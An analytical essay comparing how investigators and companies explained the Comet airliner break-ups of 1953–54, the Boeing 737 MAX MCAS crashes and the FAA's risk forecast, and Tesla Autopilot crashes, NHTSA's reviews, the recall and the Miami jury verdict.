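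Duffey's account also has limits. He did not date his visit to the hangar, so he may have seen work that BOAC ordered because of the Calcutta accident. Airlines regularly find cracks at inspections and repair or replace the parts, and Cohen was told that most aircraft develop some. Cohen's report on the Elba accident mentions cracks in the skin of the Comet's rear body, where the jet exhaust buffeted it, so cracks in the nearby tail are plausible. But the report does not mention a programme of replacing tailplanes, which counts slightly against Duffey's recollection because the inquiry discussed cracks at length.

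The RAE considered whether a pilot might overload the tail by overcontrolling after a gust. Its test pilots thought the Comet's controls were unlikely to lead them into difficulty, and simulator experiments supported this view. Records from earlier Comet flights also suggested that an aircraft was unlikely to meet a sufficiently violent gust at the height where the Elba accident happened. These results helped to rule out a tail failure near Elba, but they are much weaker evidence against one in a Comet flying below 10,000 feet in a Bengal thunderstorm.

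### The Air Safety Board's doubt

On 5 March 1954, while BOAC's Comets were still out of passenger service after the Elba accident, the Air Safety Board advised the minister on whether to let them fly again. It thought a very severe gust would account for Calcutta but could not rule out "some other cause which was possibly common to both disasters". It recommended returning the Comets to service after the planned modifications and flight tests, on the grounds that everything humanly possible had been done to make them safe.

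The FAA wrongly attributes this advice to the minister who received it. It also shortens the sentence about Calcutta, omitting the condition that the aircraft met an exceptional gust. Aerossurance repeats both errors. In the shortened version, the Board seems to call Calcutta "completely accounted for" and then contradict itself. Paragraph 56 of Cohen's report gives the full text, in which the Board says that a strong enough gust would explain the accident, but that nobody had shown there was one.

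Its members were well placed to judge. They included Arnold Hall, the director of the RAE, whose staff had been examining the Calcutta wreckage, and Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, which had approved the Comet. The RAE had told journalists that the Calcutta accident probably had nothing to do with fatigue, but six weeks later the board on which Hall sat was still unwilling to rule out a common cause.

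But the minute is weak evidence for cabin fatigue, because the Board did not suggest what the common cause might be. It had no explanation for Elba, so it could hardly rule out a connection with another break-up. The Board's doubt could equally have been about the tail, the controls or a fire. By the time Cohen reported, investigators knew that the Elba cabin had burst, which allowed a much more useful comparison with Calcutta.

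### What Cohen concluded

Cohen discussed the Indian court's storm finding in paragraph 25 of his February 1955 report. He wrote that nobody had suspected cabin fatigue when that court sat, but that the evidence at his own inquiry gave "no sufficient reason for doubting the conclusion of the Indian Court". By then he knew about the tank test and the fatigue beside the Elba aircraft's roof window, and he had three technical assessors to advise him.

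Still, Cohen's statement falls short of an independent finding on Calcutta. The government had appointed him to investigate Elba and Naples, and had refused to extend the inquiry. Paragraph 25 does not cover the order in which G-ALYV broke up, the pressure in its cabin or how many flights it had made. Cohen also declined to doubt a conclusion that had left open whether gusts or the pilot's handling overloaded the aircraft, so his view does not settle that question.

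The FAA counts two references to Calcutta in Cohen's report, but paragraph 155, on the Comet's controls, contains another. One of the Indian court's assessors had criticised the controls, which apparently prompted the court's recommendation to give pilots a better feel of the air loads. Cohen's inquiry heard only a passing reference to this. Most of its evidence on the controls concerned the break-out force, which is the effort needed to start moving the column. Pilots disagreed about whether this force was too high.

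Twenty months after the Indian court had raised the subject, Cohen recommended that de Havilland and the Air Registration Board reconsider the control system in the light of both criticisms. De Havilland told the inquiry that it was looking into reducing the break-out force from 18–20 lb. This would make the column easier to move, but would not make it grow heavier as the load on the tail increased. If Haddon broke the tail by pulling too hard, he did so without that increasing resistance to warn him.

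### Why the 1953 cabin test misled de Havilland

The dates of proposed cabin fatigue tests make it less likely that the storm finding, whether or not it was correct, delayed the discovery of cabin fatigue by making people less curious about the Comet's structure. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, had learnt of the concern about fatigue in pressure cabins through a committee on military transport aircraft. In October 1952, more than six months before Calcutta, draft military requirements called for 10,000 applications of pressure to a test cabin. The Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft in June 1953, within a month of the Indian report.

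De Havilland started its own fatigue test in July, so it was investigating the right part of the aircraft soon after the storm finding. By September the front section of a test cabin had been brought to working pressure 18,000 times, apparently including 2,000 in earlier tests, before a crack spread from a small defect in the metal. This looked like more than enough, because the company wanted the cabin to last about 10,000 flights.

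The main problem was that de Havilland had already used the same section for strength tests, including two at double the working pressure. These had permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points near the windows. When engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched areas. When they next applied the working pressure, it had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull on the metal there.

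A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. At the RAE's estimate of 43,000 lb per square inch under working pressure, the corner would reach 86,000 at double pressure if the metal stayed elastic. Suppose instead that it starts to stretch permanently at 55,000 and holds at that stress. Releasing the pressure then reduces the stress by 86,000, leaving the corner compressed at 31,000. The next normal flight produces:

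stress at the corner = −31,000 + 43,000 = 12,000 lb per square inch

A cabin that had never had the overload would reach 43,000 on the same flight. Real metal behaves less simply than this, but the overload could clearly make a test section last longer than the cabins in service. G-ALYU had never been pressurised above 11 lb, about a third above normal, and it failed after roughly a sixth as many pressurisations as the test section.

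The section also differed from a complete cabin. De Havilland had closed the open end with a stiff bulkhead, which affected the stress around the nearby windows, and had not fitted all the windows. The Air Registration Board had proposed a test pressure above the working pressure to allow for differences between cabins. De Havilland applied the working pressure or slightly more, and relied on many repetitions for its margin.

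Variation between cabins should alone have made the test result of 18,000 flights less reassuring. If the test section was among the strongest, and the strongest cabins lasted nine times as long as the weakest, the weakest might last only 2,000 flights. That was far short of 10,000, but well above the 800 or so that the busiest Comet had made by July 1953. On this reading, de Havilland could reasonably keep the Comets flying for the time being, but not for the planned ten years. The Naples aircraft lasted only 900 flights, so the test was misleading even with a generous allowance for variation.

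Harper told Cohen he had known that earlier overloads might prolong the section's life. He thought the margin was large enough to cover this, and Cohen considered his conclusion reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. Cohen treated the overloads as at least a partial explanation of the difference, since nobody could prove how much was due to ordinary variation. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been strength-tested.

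### Whether the storm finding delayed the discovery

After Elba, the 1953 test influenced the search much more clearly than the storm finding did. The committee under C. Abell of BOAC considered fatigue, but mainly in the wing, because the prototype had developed cracks near its wheel-wells during RAE tests. It thought fire was the most likely cause of the accident. Harper and R. E. Bishop, de Havilland's chief designer, still believed that the 18,000 pressurisations removed any doubt about the cabin.

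An open verdict from the Indian court would probably not have changed their minds. It might have made the search for the first part to break more urgent, but that search led to the tail. It could have prompted more tests of the tailplanes and controls, which might have found the fault that Duffey suspected. Nothing at Calcutta pointed to the cabin, and by September de Havilland had a cabin test result that seemed excellent.

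The storm finding may have mattered more to the decision to resume flights in March 1954. Without it, the Air Safety Board would have faced two unexplained break-ups in just over eight months and might have kept the Comets grounded. The Naples aircraft broke up 16 days after services resumed, killing 21 people. A longer grounding would have saved them even if nobody had yet discovered the fatigue. But the Board knew that the storm might not explain the Calcutta crash and recommended flying anyway, so the finding does not fully account for its decision.

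Hall ordered a repeated pressure test of a complete cabin on 18 April, ten days after the Naples accident. He did so mainly because the Elba and Naples accidents were similar, and because the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. The cabin had failed by 24 June, 67 days later. De Havilland and the RAE could perhaps have done such a test a year earlier, but they would have needed a reason to distrust the 1953 result.

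Including Calcutta would have confused Hall's comparison. A cause common to all three accidents would have had to break up a Comet at low altitude, with its cabin at less than about half its normal load, and take off the tailplanes first. Cabin fatigue does not fit any of these conditions, so an investigator who insisted on one explanation for all three accidents might have looked elsewhere and taken longer to find the fatigue.

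## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed 132 days apart. A Lion Air flight fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The interval was close to the 128 days between the Comet accidents at Rome and Karachi. In both intervals, pilots received a warning but the aircraft was not changed.

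The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members of the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from internal documents of Boeing and the FAA, the American regulator, which confirmed several of the main facts in writing.

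### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its stability at a large angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing also wanted airlines to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack became too large.

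MCAS worked by tilting the tailplane. When a 737 pilot moves the control column, only the elevators move, which are the hinged parts at the rear of the tailplane. An electric motor can tilt the whole tailplane to hold the nose up or down without effort from the pilot, which is called trimming. If the motor tilts the tailplane too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull on the column to stay level, and may eventually be unable to pull hard enough.

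The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS relied on one. If that sensor wrongly showed a large angle, the software lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. It could move the tailplane for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds after the pilot released them. As long as the reading stayed wrong, the cycle could repeat until the crew used two other switches to cut off the trim motor.

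A pilot who fully reversed each movement would be no worse off the next time. If he reversed only part of it, the error grew:

total error = number of cycles × (movement by MCAS − correction by the pilot)

Suppose that each time MCAS activated, it moved the tailplane 2 units nose-down on the trim scale, and the pilot then reversed 1.5 of them. After six activations, the tailplane would be 3 units too far nose-down, although the pilot had reversed three-quarters of every movement. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

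Boeing had considered repeated activation of MCAS and rated it no worse than a single activation. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) traces this rating to two assumptions. Boeing assumed that the largest movement would be 0.6 units, which a pilot could manage with the column alone, and that the pilot would fully restore the trim before MCAS started again. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer pointed out that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but otherwise did not think it was a safety problem.

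The first assumption also went out of date. According to JATR (2019), a review by ten aviation authorities, MCAS changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not update its hazard table to match the version the FAA certified.

### The first explanations of the Lion Air accident

In their preliminary report, Indonesian investigators named equipment failures and inadequate safety measures at the airline as contributing factors, according to DW. The flight recorder showed that an automatic system had kept pushing the nose down, but investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said it was "too early to conclude" whether this had contributed.

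Evidence supported the explanation that the problem was specific to this aircraft. One of its sensors had failed, and the pilots on its previous flight had also reported problems. Unlike the investigators at Rome, the investigators here had a broken part, which led them directly to the software that used its readings.

On 6 November, eight days after the accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Pilots were to watch for the tailplane moving without a command, together with at least one other sign, such as a stall warning on one side, speed or altitude readings that disagreed, or increasing force on the control column. They were then to follow the existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer" (a tailplane that keeps moving on its own) and cut off the trim motor.

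The list included an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which would have been especially useful, but a software error stopped it from working on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but alluded to it in the bulletin only by writing that the alert would appear if the airline had bought a certain option.

Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft of the directive but then removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, explained that a name missing from the pilots' manuals might have confused them in an emergency. This is a fair point about an emergency, when a pilot needs the remedy more than the cause, but a weaker reason for leaving the name out of a document that pilots could study on the ground. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many had asked for more information,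 and most MAX crews then learned that it existed.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was "clearly insufficient" to prevent a second accident. She said the signs were not clear enough to identify an MCAS failure, which looked quite different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the FAA had not required any training. BOAC's warning against raising the Comet's nose too far had a similar weakness.

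On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, briefed two leading members of the House Transportation Committee on the Lion Air crash. According to the committee, he and his colleagues put most of the blame on the pilots and called the crash a "one-off".

### The FAA's risk assessment of December 2018

By then the FAA had its own forecast of further accidents, which it had prepared on 3 December, 97 days before the Ethiopian crash. The forecast followed a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). According to the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, its engineers use this method when a safety problem appears in airliners already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) says the method is needed because only an aircraft out of service is absolutely safe. A regulator therefore has to judge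 how much risk is tolerable.

The FAA forecast more than 15 fatal accidents and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never corrected MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force. The House Transportation Committee says the forecast covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figures as 15.4 accidents and 2,921 deaths, but over 30 to 40 years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as about 45 years.

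The forecast depended on an assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing recorded in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the other 99 were supposed to succeed within 10 seconds. If the FAA simply multiplied the number of false activations by the share of crews that would fail, it must have expected about 1,540 activations:

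15.4 / 0.01 = 1,540

Over 30 years, this is about one a week somewhere in the world. Almost every time, the crew was supposed to save the aircraft.

DeFazio also said the risk did not meet the FAA's criterion of "10 to the minus 9", which normally means one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the forecast is equivalent to one fatal accident in about 28 million hours, or about 36 times the rate the criterion allows.

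The FAA, however, expected MCAS to be corrected by July 2019, rather than left unchanged for 30 years, and a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that a correction might take about six weeks. The fleet was also still small, with about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air accident and 387 at the time of the Ethiopian one. The table gives a rough estimate of the risk before July, assuming that deliveries continued at the same rate and that accidents rise in proportion to the share of crews that fail. Only the 15.4 is the FAA's figure.

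| Crews that fail to respond properly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Fatal accidents from December 2018 to July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.2 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of a fatal accident before the correction was about 1 in 40. This makes the decision to keep the MAX flying easier to understand than the figure of 15 crashes does. It was still a large risk for a full airliner. But if half the crews failed, another crash before July was more likely than not. The decision therefore depended heavily on an assumed failure rate that nobody had tested on ordinary airline crews with all the alarms sounding.

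The Ethiopian accident was strong evidence against that number. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a fatal accident in the 97 days after the assessment was about 1 in 100. The accident could have been bad luck, or the sensors may have failed more often than the FAA expected, but the FAA is at least as likely to have overestimated how well crews would cope.

An FAA representative defended the decision in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, saying that the unsafe condition had been clear from the start and that such assessments often overstate the danger. DeFazio answered a similar argument by saying that no comparable analysis of other aircraft had predicted more than 10 fatal accidents, according to Marco Eagle. Even if the method usually exaggerates, the FAA had little reason to expect that here, because one of the assessment's main assumptions was so favourable.

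### What the regulator already knew

The FAA issued the directive before the forecast was made, so the 15.4 figure cannot have prompted it, as The Columbian reports. In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA said that when it issued the directive it had already decided that Boeing must change MCAS. FAA staff took the analysis to a review board on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, and a Boeing safety engineer observed each meeting. The board presumably saw a draft at the first meeting, because the analysis was not yet finished.

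The biggest difference from the Comet is that the FAA knew within days of the Lion Air accident that the MAX had a design fault. After the Comet accident at Rome, nobody is known to have estimated how often pilots would raise the nose too far. The FAA's confidence in pilots made correcting the MAX's fault seem less urgent. Bahrami told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them "to do certain things".

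Neither the FAA nor Boeing published the forecast. Bahrami, the official who briefed Congress, told the staff that he was not familiar with its details. On 30 January, Boeing wrote to the FAA that the changes MCAS made to the aircraft did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and proposed reading as the only training.

Boeing and the FAA also checked whether Boeing had followed the rules in designing MCAS. Boeing told the FAA in December that it had found no violation, although it had never fully analysed a false reading from one sensor. A draft FAA review of 8 February also found no violation. Like Brown's search for malfunctions at Rome, these checks could not show whether the aircraft was safe, because Boeing could follow every rule and still rely on a bad assumption about pilots.

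### The dispute over the crews

Boeing and the FAA had a serious argument that the pilots could have stopped MCAS. Cutting off the trim motor stops MCAS whatever triggered it, and 737 pilots already had to know the checklist for doing so. The argument is stronger for the Ethiopian accident. The Lion Air crew had never been told about MCAS, but the Ethiopian accident happened four months after Boeing and the FAA sent out the procedure for stopping it. According to a press report cited by the House Transportation Committee, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures.

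People outside Boeing were also concerned about pilots' skills. JATR recommended that the FAA review whether crews could handle a badly trimmed aircraft, and the FAA planned to test how well pilots could trim it by hand.

The main argument on the other side was that the pilots had too little time and too many distractions. The FAA's guidance allowed a pilot four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. In a simulator in late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but could find no evidence that it had told the FAA. One slow response does not show how many crews would fail, but a test pilot at the manufacturer probably knew the aircraft better than most airline pilots, and he was not responsible for passengers.

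A real failure also set off several alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly without accounting for the effect of these alarms. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that, in his experience, the shock of a sudden emergency interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse it. Michael Gillen, a researcher at the University of North Dakota, found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled. They may be able to carry out a well-practised procedure sooner, but with MCAS they first had to work out which procedure applied.

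The FAA eventually conceded part of this, telling the U.S. House of Representatives that the response times used in certification "failed to take into account the full range of pilot experience" around the world. The agency's forecast depended on 99 crews in 100 succeeding, so the number of ordinary crews who would fail mattered much more than whether a good crew could save the aircraft.

In their final report of October 2019, the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors rather than blaming the pilots or the design alone, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) summarises these factors as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance lapses. The preliminary account of equipment failures and the airline's safety measures was therefore incomplete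 rather than wrong. Airlines could have caught the faulty sensor or trained their crews better, but a single sensor failure could still have caused the same emergency on any MAX.

### The grounding and the redesign

After the Ethiopian accident, regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA did not, and on the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said a review of the available data had shown "no systemic performance issues".

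The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the flight paths of the two aircraft, laid over each other, matched closely. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, a condition for MCAS to operate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they had to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon. Connecting the accidents had taken three days, which was quick by the standards of the 1950s. But the FAA already knew what fault to look for, and it had still required proof that the second accident was similar to the first before acting.

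Boeing then redesigned the software. Matthew Kiefer, a member of an independent board that advised the FAA, described four main changes to the House Transportation Committee:

- The software compares both sensors and switches off the automatic trim system if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It keeps track of corrections the pilot makes while MCAS is working.
- It limits how far the automatic system can trim the nose down.
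- The flight control computers check each other's trim commands and stop automatic trimming if they disagree.

The first change deals directly with the failure in both accidents and does not require the pilot to recognise anything. The drooped leading edge did much the same for the Comet. JATR stated the general principle that designers should remove or reduce hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots.

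The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet, according to HSToday. The FAA agreed. A written record made in December 2018 could have shown who was accepting the risk of another accident, and that the decision assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

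## AI failures attributed to the user: driver assistance and chatbots

Boeing relied on trained pilots to cope with MCAS. Companies that sell AI products to the public cannot rely on training, but when someone dies they similarly argue that the driver ignored the warnings or that the chatbot's user broke the terms of use. There is often good evidence for this explanation, but it covers only the one case. The Comet accidents suggest also checking whether the design made the user's error likely and whether the same failure happened to people with no connection to each other.

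Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has a longer public record than chatbots do, because American officials have been investigating it since 2016. The evidence on chatbots comes mostly from lawsuits and the companies that make them.

### The Williston crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, meaning that the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time and be ready to take over. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the Tesla went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing him.

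The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator responsible for car recalls, closed its investigation in January 2017. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) reported that the agency had found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic brakes. The brakes had not reacted to the side of the truck, but Tesla had designed them to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA asked a dozen other manufacturers, and none said its system could brake for crossing traffic.

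NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 74 mph a car covers about 760 feet in that time, and it can stop in roughly 260 feet with hard braking on a dry road. The driver could have braked more than four seconds after the truck became visible and still stopped short of it. His inattention was therefore a cause of his death.

Tesla had also warned him. It told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and only with their full attention. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the dashboard displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel.

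NHTSA's finding that everything had performed as designed resembles the British finding on the Rome accident that no part of the Comet had malfunctioned. But NHTSA also asked whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might become distracted or fall asleep, and NHTSA thought they had dealt with the risk adequately. It described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable".

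Two notes to NHTSA's report set a stricter standard than its conclusion. In one, the agency wrote that a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a safety defect in American law. In the other, it wrote that drivers do not always read manuals, so manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind". The principle was right, but Autopilot had been on the road for only 15 months and NHTSA had few crashes to apply it to. In several of them, drivers were confused about whether Autosteer was on. NHTSA described these crashes as isolated events with different contributing factors, which may have been a fair reading of so few cases.

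NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. But it counted every mile driven after the installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, so the figure did not measure how safe the cars were while Autosteer was steering. NHTSA added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

### Why the safety board also faulted the design

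The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, reached a different conclusion eight months later. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it had allowed the car driver to stop driving for long periods.

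The car's data supported this. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of that time. At one point Autopilot kept running for almost six minutes without detecting them. He had also used it on roads Tesla had not intended it for. The car could identify the type of road, but Tesla had not programmed it to block Autopilot on those roads.

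The Board also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car measured small turning forces on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at something else. The Board added that people are poor at monitoring automation, citing research going back to 1993. If a system handles the road correctly for half an hour, the driver has less and less reason to watch it, yet still has to react within seconds when it fails.

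Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, said that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention, according to Good Morning America. The Board recommended that manufacturers prevent such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to detect whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla had already changed the timing of its warnings in September 2016 and made Autopilot lock out drivers who repeatedly ignored them. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

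### Delray Beach and the pattern across drivers

On 1 March 2019, almost 18 months after the Board made these recommendations, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway at Delray Beach, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and was travelling at 69 mph. He did not brake or steer away, and the car lost its roof as it went under the trailer. The accident was nearly the same as the earlier one, though the road, driver and model of car were different.

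The NTSB had earlier treated Autopilot's design as something that contributed to one driver's mistake. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, it again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. But it also blamed Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that manufacturers had set such limits.

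Two crashes are still weak evidence of a pattern among hundreds of thousands of cars. NHTSA began collecting much more evidence in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. When it upgraded the investigation in 2022, it set out to examine whether Autopilot increased the risk by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. The British investigator at Rome had not asked whether the Comet's cockpit and controls made pilot error more likely.

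### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA published the results in April 2024 in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or there was too little evidence.

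| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer without realising | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Set aside | 377 | 15 |

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 per cent of the crashes with usable braking data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

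These times are longer than ordinary lapses of attention. In 2017 NHTSA cited General Motors research in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. A driver who fails to react to something visible for ten seconds has probably stopped supervising the car. Seven-second distractions, which NHTSA had called uncommon in 2017, began to look typical of one kind of Autopilot crash.

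NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". This weakens the argument that they had ignored the warnings, because a driver could satisfy every check the car made and still not be watching the road. Comet pilots had a similarly incomplete check in the rumble of the nosewheel.

Comparison with other makes gave more evidence about the design. When a driver using another company's system turned the wheel slightly, the steering assistance paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the turn and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that would do a lot for them. Other companies used words such as "assist" or "team" in their systems' names, and NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead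 people to trust the system too much.

The review's main weakness is that nobody knew the crash rate. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes reported to police. Inattentive drivers also crash cars that have no automation. To prove that Autopilot made such crashes more common, NHTSA would have needed to compare similar drivers on similar roads, with and without it. The review is strong evidence that the failure recurred across unrelated drivers, and good evidence that the design encouraged it. It does not show whether Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused.

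### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

Tesla recalled all its American cars with Autopilot, about 2 million, on 12 December 2023. In its filing, quoted by NHTSA, it wrote that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This wording presents drivers' misuse of Autopilot as a reason to change the car. However, Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis.

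Tesla's remedy was a software update sent to cars remotely. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99 per cent, an excellent result for a recall, but the figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update worked, and in April 2024, as it closed the original investigation, it opened another into the update. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Without a crash rate from before the update, 20 crashes among 2 million cars are weak evidence that it failed, but NHTSA had also tested updated cars. With the cabin camera covered, its testers could find no difference in when the warnings began.

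This test matters because the remedy was mostly stronger warnings. If a driver can cover the camera and the car then behaves as before, the update is least effective for the drivers most determined to avoid supervising the car. Boeing's redesign of MCAS did not have this problem, because the software compared both sensors whatever the pilot did.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, which drivers must still supervise. In March 2026 it moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

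### The Miami verdict

A jury had to divide the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

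McGee had been careless, and he had settled with the victims before the trial. In August 2025 the jury still put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

In its defence, Tesla blamed the driver alone. It argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops. After the verdict, it stressed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. This is a serious point, because even a perfect driver-monitoring system could not have slowed the car while he kept his foot down. Such a system might, however, have made him look up sooner or taught him on earlier trips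 not to rely on Autopilot.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, arguing that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states support Tesla and have asked the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. Business groups have also intervened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This argument would limit how far a court could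 compare Tesla with other makes, a comparison that helped Tesla in 2017, when no company's brakes could handle crossing traffic, but counted against it in 2024, when other companies supervised drivers better.

The victims' side says that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla says the driver's recklessness caused it, not any defect, as Curley (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

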